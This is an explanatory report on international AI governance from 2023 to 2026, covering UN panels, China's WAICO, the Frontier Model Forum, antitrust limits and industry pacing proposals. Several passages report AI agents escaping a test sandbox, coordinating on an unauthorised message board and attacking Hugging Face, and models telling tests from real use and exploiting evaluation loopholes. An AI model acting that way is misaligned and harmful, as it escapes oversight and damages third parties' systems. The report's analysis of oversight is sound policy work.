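Governments have a much larger role in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed climate research since 1988, than in the UN's AI panel. They help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists assess the evidence and write the full report. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, compares the two panels in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

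| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final say on the text | Chair and writing team | The 40 members | Scientists for the full report; governments for the summary |
| Governments' part | Nominate advisers, who comment on the draft | Nominate candidates, appoint members, and hear updates from the co-chairs | Help to set questions, review drafts, approve the summary |
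| Who makes the procedures | The British government published them | The panel itself | A plenary of all member states |
| Pace | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | One report a year, plus briefs | Six to seven years per cycle |

Line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the findings. A minister whose delegation has accepted a sentence will find it awkward to call it biased at the next climate negotiation. A finding that has survived objections from oil exporters, small islands and large industrial economies also carries political weight that scientists alone cannot give it.

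The process is slow, however, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The delay would be worse for AI. A six-year cycle that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would end in late 2028. The UN's AI panel published its September brief about two months after the last events it covered. If all member states had had to approve that text, the United States could have held up every sentence about OpenAI. Under the same rule, China could hold up any finding about a Chinese developer.

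Countries disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the UN's scientific panel on AI when they designed it. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel and more influence over nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution was closer to the richer countries' position. As a result, the panel can work quickly and criticise powerful countries' companies, but no government has committed itself to anything the panel has found. States keep some control over the panel's future because the General Assembly can reconsider its terms during the session that begins in September 2027.

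The resolution also does not set out how the panel should work, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. On the day of the appointments, Britain's representative urged the members to decide how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those decisions. Five months later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the July report still did not explain how members reached conclusions or ranked their subjects. They thought its broad consensus obscured disagreements that the panel had a mandate to document. The British rules for Bengio's other report are better on this point because they specify how the writers should handle dissenting views.

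### A route open to Chinese and Western researchers

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together researchers and policy specialists from China, North America, Europe and elsewhere. Participants attend as individuals and agree on a public statement, and the dialogues have no mandate from any government. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first one in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Later meetings took place in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025.

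These statements give the kind of advice that the two official groups have to avoid. In Beijing, the participants proposed red lines. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. Nor should any system be able to mislead its developers about how close it is to doing these things. In Venice, they asked states to prepare together for AI emergencies and to support research on ways to check safety claims across borders.

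The United States opposed the UN panel and did not nominate an adviser to the 2026 safety report, so meetings of scientists that do not depend on governments are useful. American and Chinese scientists can agree on how to describe a danger even when their governments would not sit on the same committee. But, as at Asilomar, the organisers choose who attends, and the people affected have no say. The biologists at Asilomar had a funding agency to enforce their advice, but no government or company has to respond to a statement from the scientists' meetings in Beijing or Venice.

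Many of the same people take part in the Dialogues and the official work. Russell, Yao and Zhang were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report, as were Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who now sit on the UN panel. Bengio has led or helped to lead all three efforts. Similar conclusions from these efforts, such as those about loss of control, are therefore weaker confirmation than similar conclusions from three unconnected groups would be. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of its best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but say readers need to know how the panel chose its priorities.

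### How independent can the scientists be?

Governments do not control the wording of either report, and the UN's findings do not need approval from UN officials. Access to evidence is the harder problem, because the General Assembly asked its panel to synthesise existing research and gave the members no power to inspect a laboratory or demand a document. The panel cannot include a dangerous ability in its synthesis if the developer that discovers it keeps the result to itself.

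The panel's July report acknowledges much of this. It calls the institutions needed for independent assessment "embryonic" and says that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15%. *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, a Reuters account of the report in Business Standard, says that existing safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies disclose. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel nevertheless relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, and did not explain how it corrected for that.

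The panel's September brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research. An outside investigation is better evidence than a company's own account, but it still depends on the developer opening its records. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate, because another company had already made the attack public. A developer has much less reason to call in investigators when nobody outside has noticed a fault.

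Even with access to every test result, scientists could miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A general right of access is also unlikely soon. *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), an opinion article in PassBlue, notes that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in opening its laboratories to a multilateral body. The article finds some hope in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also looked politically impossible in 1953 and was operating four years later.

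Scientists' ties to the industry are another concern. Oweke counts four of the UN panel's 40 members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and says that industry pays for much AI research, which steers it towards commercial uses. Such ties do not prove bias. People who have built frontier models may know better than anyone where the tests fail, and banning everyone with past or present links would exclude much of the field.

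The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a compromise. Its main committee would have had no members with direct ties to industry or government. Companies would have advised through a separate council, and each working group could have included up to three specialists with industry links. The panel could then have drawn on companies' knowledge while people who did not work for them made the final assessment. The General Assembly instead relied on disclosure of such ties.

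Disclosure works only if somebody can act on it. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable public database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. In July they found that the UN panel had published no individual declarations. It had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. They propose a simple remedy, which is to publish the declarations and set rules for when a member must step aside.

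Even a panel with perfect data and no conflicts of interest could not settle how much danger people should accept. Suppose scientists agreed that releasing a certain model carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone start a deadly epidemic, but would also speed up the search for new medicines. A country whose hospitals lack drugs might accept that risk, while a country with good hospitals might refuse it. More research could improve the estimates of risk and benefit, but it would not settle whose preference should count when the model is available in both countries.

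Scientists cannot yet say how likely the gravest risks are. Tucker and colleagues quote the September brief as saying that "no reliable estimate" exists for outcomes such as human extinction. The brief is not permitted to prescribe a limit on such risks, and no international body has set one. Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own limit.

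## The UN dialogue and China's proposals, 2023–2026: forums built on state membership

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Chinese government both argue that rules for AI should come from a forum in which every state has a seat. In a July speech in Shanghai, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, Guterres (2026) said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

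The argument for state membership starts from the fact that people in every country live with the effects of frontier AI, so they should all have a say in its rules. No worldwide election could give them that say. Only governments claim to represent whole populations and are recognised by other governments as doing so, so a forum that leaves out a country's government also leaves out its people. A summit where the host chooses the guests doesn't guarantee every country a say, however many it invites, because the next host can invite fewer.

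### Which states were missing

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI counted the members of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, a G7 statement and the Bletchley Declaration. Only seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 belonged to none. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) repeats the first figure and adds that all seven countries are developed. But only the G7's seven member countries could have joined its statement, so the first figure could not have been higher. The 118 is better evidence of exclusion, although that number has since fallen. Only 75 countries had belonged to any of the earlier initiatives, and 89 backed the New Delhi declaration, so at least 14 of its backers were new.

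*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) similarly finds that the OECD principles, the Global Partnership on AI and the EU's AI Act are gaining influence without the participation of most marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. Part of the explanation is practical, because diplomats whose government has no AI policy have little to defend, even if they are invited. About 13 African countries had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025, and only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet.

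Their absence affects which dangers get attention. The African Union's 2024 strategy sorts AI's risks into four groups: environmental, system-level, structural, and risks to African values. It covers electronic waste, data centres that threaten water supplies, unequal access to AI and the erosion of local knowledge. The safety frameworks that companies wrote after Seoul concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

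### A forum for all states, without decisions

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, in the same resolution that set up the UN scientific panel. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. According to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025), the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, in Geneva or New York, alongside another UN conference. It covers subjects including safety, human rights, open-source AI and the gap between rich and poor countries, but not military AI.

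States agreed on these rules largely because the meeting makes no decisions. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session. Delegations do not vote on the summary, so no government can block it or be required to accept it. This helps explain why the United States let the resolution pass, although six months later it forced a vote on the panel's members.

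The co-chairs of the second session have the harder task of seeking common understandings on priorities for international AI governance (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026). They may not get another chance, because the Dialogue's current mandate covers no later sessions.

Companies, academics and civil society can speak and send written submissions. The United Nations also invited both them and states to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions. But the President of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs of the Dialogue itself, and has chosen ambassadors to the UN both times.

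Governments and other participants met partly in separate sessions. On the first morning in Geneva, governments had two hours in plenary to discuss the benefits of AI, and everyone else then had one hour on the same subject, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In the afternoon, the discussions of AI's opportunities and of bridging AI divides ran at the same time, so a small country that sent one person had to miss one of them.

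### Geneva, July 2026

The first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, with ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and over 1,000 organisations other than governments. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants, but it covers a week of three overlapping events, which may account for the difference. On either count, the meeting drew many more countries than the 118 or so in New Delhi.

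Other figures need more care. In his opening speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres described an open door and said "193 nations are stepping through it — together". The UN has 193 members, but by its own count at least 30 of them sent no delegation. A figure of 111 countries new to AI debates, also attributed to Guterres, is best treated as unconfirmed. It appears neither in that speech nor in the one he gave in Shanghai 11 days later. In Geneva he said, without giving a number, that most nations had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures. The closest published count is the advisory body's 118, but it measures membership of seven initiatives, and a country outside all seven could still have debated AI elsewhere.

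Before the session, the organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The submissions may not be representative, since anyone with the time and interest could write one. Still, the difference is awkward for a forum that bases its legitimacy on governments speaking for everybody.

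The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI promises a great deal for development but has wide social and economic effects, and countries need the capacity to shape it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment and cooperation must continue.
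- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of the four would require a frontier developer to do anything. Guterres had asked for more in his opening speech, including common minimum standards for frontier systems and common methods of checking their risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge under which companies would test any system children can access, prevent it from producing sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to human help. Child protection may be the most likely subject for a real agreement, because rival governments can support it without giving up a strategic advantage.

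Critics disagreed about whom to blame for the session's limited results. Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, accuses the UN of confusing consultation with collaboration. He writes that governments were at the centre, while companies, open-source developers and civil society were guests. He also found the United States and China reluctant to make collective commitments, and thought delegates avoided discussing corporate monopolies, mass surveillance and job losses to prevent disagreement. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told him that some major frontier developers did not attend. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* criticises speakers for mentioning corporate responsibility and government misuse but seldom saying who was responsible for what.

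Giving companies and campaigners a larger role would not have solved the problem Komaitis describes, because it could not make Washington and Beijing commit themselves if they were unwilling. The absence of developers is more damaging than the absence of rights groups, because developers hold the information needed to discuss frontier safety.

Some supporters of the Dialogue have a more modest aim for it. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing initiatives and help them work together, without a global regulator. Shared incident reporting is one possible area of cooperation, because a government learns more from a failure abroad if both countries describe failures in the same way.

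### Why the United States objects

The United States was absent when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, though Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and no other country objected.

Kratsios repeated the point in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that too many forums, including the Dialogue, "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'* also reports his view that talk of safety gives officials an excuse for central control, which governments could use for tyranny. He also argues that policies based on speculative risks protect established companies from competition and cut developing countries off from the AI economy.

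The objection to central control does not apply to a two-day meeting that makes no decisions, though it might apply to what some governments hope the meeting will become. Kratsios's argument about competition is stronger, because safety tests and paperwork cost a large developer a small share of its revenue but may cost a start-up in Nairobi most of its budget. He proposes local governance, in which each country makes rules for its own needs. Local rules can work for an AI tool in a hospital, but Kenya cannot regulate how a model is trained in California.

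The United States offers poorer countries access to technology. Sambad English's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes ‘sovereign AI’* lists finance from several American agencies, a Tech Corps of volunteers to help with public services, and an export programme that would include partner countries' own AI firms. At a summit in Washington in June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called the approach "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He said a country need not build every part of the technology itself and should measure its independence by what it can contribute to future breakthroughs.

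### China and equality among states

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Its central principle is that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It proposes a greater voice for developing countries and supports an international AI institution within the UN framework.

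China has its own reasons to like this principle. American controls on the export of advanced chips had been in place for a year when Xi spoke, and an equal right to develop AI implies that they are unfair. Governments can also use the words "social system" to deflect questions about whether they represent their citizens. China often negotiates at the UN alongside the G77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that makes up more than two-thirds of the membership. When the Dialogue began, China warned that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS. Iraq, speaking for the bloc and China, asked the Dialogue to address gaps in infrastructure and skills. In September 2026 China was still not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

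Yet China went on to found an organisation outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there. The agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Guterres attended the signing and the next day called the organisation the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, which gave it some of the UN's prestige.

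WAICO's 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Ten are African and 12 are Asian, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The 29 make up only 15% of the UN's members, so WAICO cannot yet claim the legitimacy of a universal forum. Because China convenes and hosts it, it also resembles the clubs of states that China criticises.

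The organisation's members are states, but companies and scientists are prominent around it. The signing preceded the World AI Conference, for which officials expected 1,400 guests, 140 forums and 300 new products, as well as an academic conference on research papers. Chinese companies may do more for China's standing abroad than its diplomats. At a meeting held on 23 July by the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, experts suggested that China had helped other countries mainly through open models, which anyone can download and adapt.

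### Three rival groups in one summer

The meeting was part of a regular series on AI cooperation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) combines the briefing that participants received with a summary of what they said. It discusses the UN Dialogue and WAICO alongside Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths.

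| | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | UN General Assembly | China | United States |
| Size in summer 2026 | 163 delegations; open to all 193 UN members | 29 founding members | 24 signatories, including the EU |
| Offer to poorer countries | An equal seat; a planned fund and training network | Help to build their own AI | Investment, and a place in American supply chains |
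| Result that summer | Co-chairs' summary | Founding agreement | Statement on AI opportunity by the United States and 34 other states; grants of $1 million to $50 million on offer |

Several participants feared that the American and Chinese groups would split the discussion into two camps. Some governments are declining to choose between them. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July.

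The participants were sceptical of both WAICO and Pax Silica. Speakers said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that it had no Western members and few African ones. The claim about African members is doubtful, since they make up a third of the membership. Several participants asked what Pax Silica could offer without a public plan. Many of its signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Giving up a vote in exchange for access is a bad trade if the supplier's government can suspend that access.

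Opinions of the UN Dialogue were warmer. Some participants saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South, broadly the world's poorer countries, to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear. These are the views of invited specialists, and Brookings does not attribute them by name.

Company heads got a bigger role in another body, the AI for Good Global Commission, which launched on 2 July and is modelled on an earlier UN commission on broadband. Its roughly 44 members include the presidents or prime ministers of countries such as Rwanda and Estonia, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. It first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, and gave priority to the 2.2 billion people still offline.

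### What an equal seat gives a small country

Equal membership affects who leads the talks and what gets decided. Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of about 50,000 people, will co-chair the 2027 session with South Korea. In the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, 117 countries voted to appoint the scientific panel over American opposition. At the Bletchley summit, states could take part only if they were invited.

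The General Assembly cannot order a state to inspect a laboratory or a company to delay a model. States that build no frontier models can outvote the two that build most of them, and those two can ignore the result. The Center on International Cooperation points out that the Dialogue's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every participant will accept.

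Guterres's requests show how slow the process is. In Geneva he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. On 24 November he asked the Security Council for both again, and for independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The day before, at the close of the Bridgetown summit, he had urged states to develop a multilateral framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The Dialogue is scheduled to meet for two days in that year, on 3 and 4 May 2027.

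Giving states equal votes also does not represent people equally. Saint Kitts and Nevis has the same single vote as India, which has nearly 30,000 times as many inhabitants. Many governments do not answer to their citizens, so Buchanan and Keohane's objection applies to the General Assembly and WAICO as much as to a summit. A defender of universal forums can reply that excluding an undemocratic government does not give its people a voice. That is a good reason to admit all states, but it does not show that their consent is enough to make a forum legitimate.

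Some useful rules don't need every state's consent. If the United States and China each required their own developers to pass safety tests, they would be using powers they already have, and people elsewhere would be safer. Other countries have a much stronger claim to a say when a rule limits what they can do or obtain, as an agreement to keep advanced models or chips from certain countries would. Universal membership matters most for rules of that kind, so a forum can be legitimate without being open to all states.

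### Two replies: capacity and market access

Supporters of universal forums argue that poorer countries need not stay weak. With skills, data and computing power, these countries could test the models they import, adapt open ones to their own languages, and have their diplomats question what companies tell them. More than 20 countries have nominated centres for a UN-supported training network, and Guterres promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for commitments with financing and measurable progress.

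Lack of money is the obvious obstacle. Guterres said in Geneva that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in a year, and that public spending on AI capacity in developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips. A well-funded laboratory in Accra with good staff and enough chips could examine any open model, but it would still need the developer's permission to examine a closed one before release.

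The other reply is that countries without frontier developers still have customers. Okolo and Raji describe the "Brussels effect", in which companies around the world adopt EU standards so they can sell in Europe. If the African Union's 55 members agreed on one set of safety requirements, a developer would have to meet them or stop selling anywhere on the continent. Guterres appeared to have something similar in mind when he said that systems with global reach must meet standards worthy of global trust.

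The EU has a single law for a large, rich market, and officials who can fine companies. The Dialogue has none of these, and most developing countries would be bargaining alone. A government that needs a foreign model for its clinics also harms itself by banning it, and the company knows this. Competition between American and Chinese suppliers gives buyers more choice, although they may use it to get a lower price instead of a safer product.

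Market access also gives a country no influence over what happens before a product reaches the market. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in training and testing, so no country's conditions of sale would have applied to them.

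## Industry-led coordination: from the Frontier Model Forum to the White House accord

OpenAI ran the training and testing in which those agents broke out, and it could have stopped either without anyone's permission. Every frontier developer has the same control over its own models. Since 2023 the leading developers have also worked together on safety through an organisation called the Frontier Model Forum.

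### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates: to identify best practice and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum focuses on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

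Only companies at or near the frontier can join the Frontier Model Forum, so universities and consumer groups cannot become members, whatever their expertise on the risks. The launch announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, defined frontier models as those that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that would have admitted only a company about to overtake all the others. Under the current definition, a model has to outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company slightly behind the leaders can qualify. According to the Forum's *Membership*, applicants must also have a record of commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work.

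The Frontier Model Forum's members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution. The founders also promised, in the Forum's *Our purpose*, an advisory board of people from a range of backgrounds. Reuters (2023) reported in October that this board had yet to be formed, and the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the director and the members' board. Under American tax law the Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the category for trade associations, although it says it does not lobby.

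The Forum publishes technical reports, issue briefs and comments on government proposals. Its subjects include biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks and companies' own safety frameworks. It also runs a fund for safety research, which started with more than $10 million from its member companies and other donors.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. If one company discovers a prompt that makes its model ignore the rules against helping with biological weapons, it can warn the others, and they can check whether the same prompt works on their models before an attacker tries it. Each company gets warnings in return, so it has a reason to take part even though nobody can force it to.

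The Forum has little power over a member that ignores its advice. Its mandates don't include monitoring or punishing members, and members' representatives control the board. A company that resigned could keep building and selling the same models.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Companies that slowed down together would give up much more than they do by exchanging warnings, and they might also break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A good motive may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument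 that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

Exchanging technical warnings carries much less legal risk. In 2014 the two federal competition authorities, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed sharing of information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their statement covers information such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. It does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development, a model's capabilities or its release date. A separate law on joint research and production gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight.

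Common safety tests are harder to classify. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can go on sale. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the authorities' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and no replacement had appeared by July 2026.

Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing use an Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Restricting access to a model that is good at finding such flaws is a sensible precaution, but it also gives members a powerful tool that their competitors cannot buy. AI Central cites a ProMarket analysis that argued the arrangement could breach the Sherman Act.

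### From the Hugging Face break-in to a call for slower progress

The break-in at Hugging Face led to public demands for joint slowdowns, which had until then been a question for lawyers. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, according to Holland & Knight. Roughly 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its products for the test.

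In the letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees then asked the US government to back an international effort. They did not speak for their employers, but AI companies compete hard for skilled staff and have reason to listen to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is an employer with a good reputation to protect, but he identifies a source of pressure that the Forum lacks.

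On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which links to the employees' letter. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The Hugging Face agents had also misbehaved in a way that could be catastrophic in more capable systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

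Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
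- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to support the parts that are legally difficult.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, with attention to how each side could verify that the other complies.

The other two steps depend on the evaluators. A company that agrees to slow down will worry that its competitors are secretly carrying on, and evaluators working inside each company could reassure it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But bank supervisors work for a public authority that can punish the bank, while evaluators under a voluntary scheme have only the access the company chooses to give them.

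The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as writing that regulation would be the most effective way to slow AI down, because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. He wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime because laws take time to pass, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### Who agreed and who objected

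Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise on evaluators within a day. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. These statements did not commit their companies to the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

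Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less convinced. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model. The delay shows that a company can put safety first without an agreement, but it doesn't help if a competitor is less careful. Amodei's second step is meant for that case.

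Amodei also asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could hold certain conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said in a personal capacity that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

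Kanter and Lehane are probably right about conversations on safety, but Amodei's plan goes further. Companies that tell each other about a flaw in their filters still decide for themselves when to release their next models. But if three companies agree to spend six months longer on testing, customers wait longer for a better product from all three, so the agreement is much more likely to need a waiver or a new law.

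Smaller companies fear that the leaders would use such an agreement against them. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules under a waiver. Il Foglio calls the plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because a restriction that Anthropic accepts voluntarily becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) repeats Kratsios's objection about the cost to start-ups. These are reasons to write the rules carefully and to have someone other than the leading companies write them, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary. A rule that applied only to frontier models would spare most start-ups, though it would most burden a company that was about to catch up.

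Critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, said that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". A hostile opinion article in The American Conservative reports that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Neither connection shows that anyone has softened a finding. But METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack concerned OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, so it reveals little about how METR would treat Anthropic.

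The plan had little appeal for China. Amodei wants companies in democracies to agree on standards first, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance. Trump also rejected a slowdown.

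### The White House accord

Less than three weeks after the essay, on 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026) reports that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch. Stan's *'This is a start'* (2026) adds that Politico confirmed the account with five people, two of whom said Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text.

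The signatories were Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

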